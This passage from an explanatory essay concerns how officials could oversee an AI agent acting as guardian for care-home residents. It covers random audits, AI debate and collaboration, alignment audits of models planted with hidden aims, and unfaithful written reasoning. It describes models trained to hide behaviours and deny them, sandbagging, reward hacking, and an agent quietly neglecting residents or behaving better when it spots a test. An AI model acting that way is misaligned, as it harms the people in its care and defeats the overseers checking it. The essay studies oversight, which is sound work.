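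The second study came closer to an audit because participants could look things up. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, along with answers from GPT-4 that were again right 75% of the time. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look up. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points would be useful for a non-expert to look up.

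After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in the group that could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and notice whatever supports an existing belief. So access to the records does not guarantee an independent inquiry. An official who has just read that the rails prevent falls may open the care notes, find a fall from before the home put up the rails, and stop looking.

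Ten other people did the same research without an AI adviser. They also averaged 73%, but the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had one. Two others scored only 50% and 58%, and ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, the official could easily look at the records before she reads the agent's report. She should also choose the records herself, since the agent won't suggest the night notes if its inquiry hasn't covered the nights.

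Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people with an AI adviser did better than both the adviser and people working alone. They concluded that the participants probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't, and otherwise deferred to it. This suggests showing the agent's report to the night carer. The official has never met Mrs Arden and knows little to check the report against, but the carer would see at once what it leaves out.

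### Checking answers against records

Questioning is more reliable when the official can compare each answer with a record that the agent cannot change. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates how many of these comparisons a person needs before accepting a claim. In its main example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule contains no clashes. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. She then repeatedly draws a requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it after enough passes.

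Mrs Arden's agent might claim that it read the night staff's notes every morning last year. If the home's computer system keeps its own log of who opened which file, the official can pick mornings at random and look them up. Suppose that the agent skipped a share *p* of the mornings and that she carries out each comparison correctly with probability *c*. The false claim then survives one check with a probability of at most 1 − *cp*. To keep the risk of accepting it at 5% or less, she needs *n* passed checks, where (1 − *cp*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. If she gets nine comparisons in ten right, the formula gives these numbers:

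| Share of mornings skipped | Passed checks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 20% | 16 |
| 10% | 32 |
| 5% | 66 |
| 1% | 332 |

A small random sample is therefore enough to detect habitual neglect, but it is a poor way to find a few bad days. To rule out the case in the last row, she would need a sample so large that she might as well read the whole year's log.

The judge can choose some checks on suspicion rather than at random. If half are random, only that half counts toward the guarantee, so she needs 66 passes instead of 32 to rule out a 10% gap. The checks based on suspicion may still find the problem much sooner.

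The rule can be very hard on an honest agent. If each of the official's mistakes makes a true claim look false, an honest agent would pass all 32 checks only about 3% of the time. In practice the official would review a failed check before acting on it, but the mathematical guarantee does not cover repeated reviews.

The method also depends on a complete list and accurate records. A log can show that the agent opened the night notes, but not that the notes mention Mrs Arden's injuries. If nobody puts "speak to the night staff" on the list, random draws will never lead the official to ask about it.

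Nobody has yet tested the method with people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports only simulations, in which one AI model questioned another without checking the answers against fixed records. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, it failed to convince the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 more than 90% of the time. When Sonnet gave its own answers to a harder set of questions, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and only 25% of the right ones. Questioning alone seems to work poorly when the questioner knows too little about the subject.

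### Two advisers who try to agree

The official could also ask two AI systems to work out together where they disagree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure, based on human mediation. Two advisers start with different answers. In each round, they look for the crux, the fact or step in the reasoning that divides them. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker AI judge gives the final answer.

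Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which the advisers had disagreed and one of them was right. They compared it with debate and with *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads two independent arguments and neither adviser replies to the other. The table gives average accuracy for two pairs of advisers:

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
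|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without advisers | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always following the better adviser | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, advisers and questions, though stronger judges did slightly better with debate. With the first pair of advisers, two independent reports did slightly better than collaboration. Over both pairs, a judge who always followed the better adviser would have beaten all three methods.

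The judge also contributed very little. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted what they had agreed in 605 of 607 cases. Since accuracy was only about 62%, many of these agreements must have been wrong. Jiang and colleagues call them "agreement traps". The Maryland guardianship courts had the same weakness, because judges rarely questioned what both lawyers had accepted.

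Mrs Arden's case would probably be harder. Jiang and colleagues chose questions on which the advisers already disagreed, whereas her agent and its rival may both start from the care plan. The researchers also assumed that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, which may not hold if the authority gives both systems the same target.

The most useful part of the procedure is the search for a crux, the fact that would settle the disagreement between the agent and the rival. The official could ask them both to name it, and they might name how Mrs Arden slept in a low bed. The official could then check that fact herself and ignore any agreement they reached. Jiang and colleagues did not test this version, since their judge only read the exchange.

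### Searching a model for a hidden aim

The official's audit examines what the agent did for Mrs Arden, while an *alignment audit* examines the AI model itself for hidden aims or habits. Researchers practise alignment audits by planting a hidden aim or habit in a model and seeing whether investigators can find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two early exercises with human investigators. In one, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams found a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its work was scored. In the other, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators had to find models that deliberately did badly in tests, and sending prompts and reading the replies was not enough to find them.

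Human teams cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or secretly favouring one country's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as success. How often it succeeded depended on its access:

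| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and the results of automated behaviour tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that altered the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a second AI that wrote many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |

Investigators did best with a wide range of prompts rather than with access to the model's internals. Internal access raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one easier group of models. On the hardest group, the average across all tools was 22.2%.

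Giving the investigator more access sometimes made it perform worse, because it followed false leads. At other times it ignored a good tool or failed to understand the results. Similarly, the appeal court in the Staufen case sent for L.'s criminal file but seems not to have discussed it. A developer's promise of "full access" therefore gives overseers less than it seems to, unless they also have the time and skill to use that access.

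One planted behaviour made the model give only positive feedback to researchers from one AI company and treat everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed this, but the investigator found it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts when a tool gave it a clue about which users to compare. A care agent might similarly work hard for residents whose relatives complain and do very little for the rest. An official who looked only at cases with a complaint would miss the residents it neglected.

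Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in models that answered medical questions. Some models recommended more aggressive treatment for young patients, some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, and some gave Asian patients lower doses. An AI investigator saw ten biased answers from a model and could then question that model for up to 15 turns. Across 163 models, the investigator was best at identifying the race bias and worst at identifying the age bias.

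Wang and colleagues used medical cases with and without the feature that triggered the bias, and an overseer could adapt this design to look for neglect. The overseer could invent two residents whose records are identical except that one has a daughter who phones every week, then count how often the agent contacts staff or objects to a restraint for each resident. No court can run the same case twice with the same human guardian. The agent might behave better if it recognised the residents as invented, so the overseer should also compare its work for real residents with and without active relatives.

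An agent could pass such a test without being diligent. It may neglect everyone equally, or it may have no hidden aim and still never think of the night staff. The planted behaviours were also things the models did or said, which an investigator can provoke, but to find an omission, the investigator must already know what the model should have done.

### Reading the agent's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and an official can read it for signs of neglect. If the agent writes that Mrs Arden has no active relatives and can wait, the official learns something a human guardian would be unlikely to put in a report.

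In Wang and colleagues' study, the investigator did much better with models that often named the bias in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). But models sometimes chose the biased answer without mentioning the bias in their reasoning. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also cites earlier research in which written reasoning left out factors that had influenced the answer.

The official should therefore act on a suspicious passage but not be reassured if she finds none. She could use software to search the reasoning in all 1,000 cases and spend her own time on the records of residents whose cases look unremarkable. The low score for age bias is a particular reason for caution, because a habit of expecting less for old people may seem so ordinary that the agent never writes it down.

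### What an inquiry would find in Mrs Arden's case

Suppose the official examines Mrs Arden's case without waiting for the rival to object. Each source would tell her something different:

| What she examines | What she would find | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answers | It accepted the rails because of the falls assessment | Anything the agent never asked about |
| The agent's messages | It wrote only to the day staff | Conversations outside the system |
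| Payments | The home hired a low bed for one week | A bed borrowed from another room, which leaves no invoice |
| Care records | Two injuries at night, if staff recorded them | Injuries that nobody wrote down |
| The night carer | The climbing, the injuries and the quiet week in the low bed | Anything the carer is afraid to say |
| Mrs Arden at night | Whether she tries to get over the rails | The problem itself, if she sleeps well that night |

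The invoice for the low bed would be especially useful because neither the care plan nor the agent's report mentions the bed. The official would ask why the home hired it and then returned it.

A visit may not settle whether Mrs Arden climbs over the rails. If she does so one night in three, a visitor has a one-in-three chance of seeing it on a single night and a 70% chance over three nights. The visit is still worth making because the night carer could tell the visitor in five minutes, and she is more likely to talk to a person who has come to the home than to a program that messages her.

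The official would miss the most in a case she never opened. She has 1,000 residents to choose from and no obvious reason to pick one whose file looks complete. If she investigates 20 at random each month, Mrs Arden has about a 22% chance of being picked within a year. A rival that reads every file could help her choose better.

### A combined design

A combined system would use the rival to suggest where to look and the official's own inquiry to find out what happened. It could work in six steps:

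1. **Choosing.** A guardianship court or care inspectorate selects the overseer and the rival. The agent's provider has no say in either choice.
2. **Testing.** Before the agent starts work, independent auditors try it on pairs of invented residents.
3. **Keeping records.** Copies of the agent's messages, the payments and the home's notes go into a store that neither the agent nor its provider can change.
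4. **Objecting.** Every month, the rival writes its strongest short objection to each care plan. It names a fact that somebody could check and estimates how likely a real failing is.
5. **Inquiring.** The overseer looks at the records before she reads either system's account. She sends visitors to the residents with the most serious objections and to some others at random.
6. **Correcting.** If she finds neglect, she can suspend the restraint, replace the agent and search its other cases for the same gap.

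To see what the rival adds, suppose again that 50 of the 1,000 residents are neglected, and that the rival's arguments lead the official to suspect 35 of them and 284 others. She can pay for 240 visits a year, and each visit to a neglected resident reveals the neglect. She would expect to find 12 of the 50 if she chose at random from all the residents, and about 26 if she chose at random from the 319 she suspects.

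But then nobody would ever visit the 15 neglected residents whom the rival had missed. If she kept 40 of the visits for residents she did not suspect were neglected, she would find about 23 neglected residents in all. She would make about three fewer discoveries a year but would begin to learn what the rival overlooks. That seems worthwhile, particularly as the rival may overlook the same residents as the agent.

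The provider should have no part in choosing the overseer or the rival, because it would prefer an undemanding overseer and a rival that seldom objects. Mrs Arden's authority isn't neutral either, since it pays for her place and may find rails cheaper than another night carer. A court or inspectorate could choose both from a register, much as Austrian judges choose children's representatives from an agency's list. It should also control the fees and decide when to replace the overseer or the rival. Otherwise both may come to depend on the provider, as German advocates depend on judges for their next case.

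The last step, replacing the agent, could be easier than replacing a human guardian. R waited almost a month for a new guardian, while the authority could install another agent the same day, though a second copy of the same model would achieve nothing. Discovering one failure could also help many residents. If the agent never contacted the night staff about Mrs Arden, a search of its messages would show within minutes how many other residents it had treated the same way.

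The evidence for the parts of this design varies considerably:

| Element | Support |
|---|---|
| Pairs of invented residents | Experiment for finding planted biases, untested for neglect |
| Overseer's own access to records and the person | Court experience only |
| Random checks against fixed records | Untested with people, though the error limits have a mathematical proof |
| Records first, agent's account second | Untested |
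| One short objection from a rival | Experiment, on programming and logic problems |
| Duty to object to every plan | Court experience only |
| Night visits | Court experience only |
| Selection by someone other than the provider | Court experience only |
| Search of all cases after one discovery | Untested |
| The whole design | Untested |

The evidence from the courts is also weaker than the table may suggest, because most of the evidence for night visits comes from the people who ran the scheme in Garmisch-Partenkirchen. A duty to object can become a formality, and an AI rival might send 1,000 nearly identical objections every month.

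An authority could test the design by dividing residents at random into four groups. The first would have only the agent, the second the agent and a rival, the third the agent and the overseer's inquiry, and the fourth all three. Nurses who did not know which group a resident was in would then visit at night and count unreported problems. With 1,000 residents and neglect in 5% of cases, each group would contain only about 12 neglected people, so several authorities would have to run the trial together.
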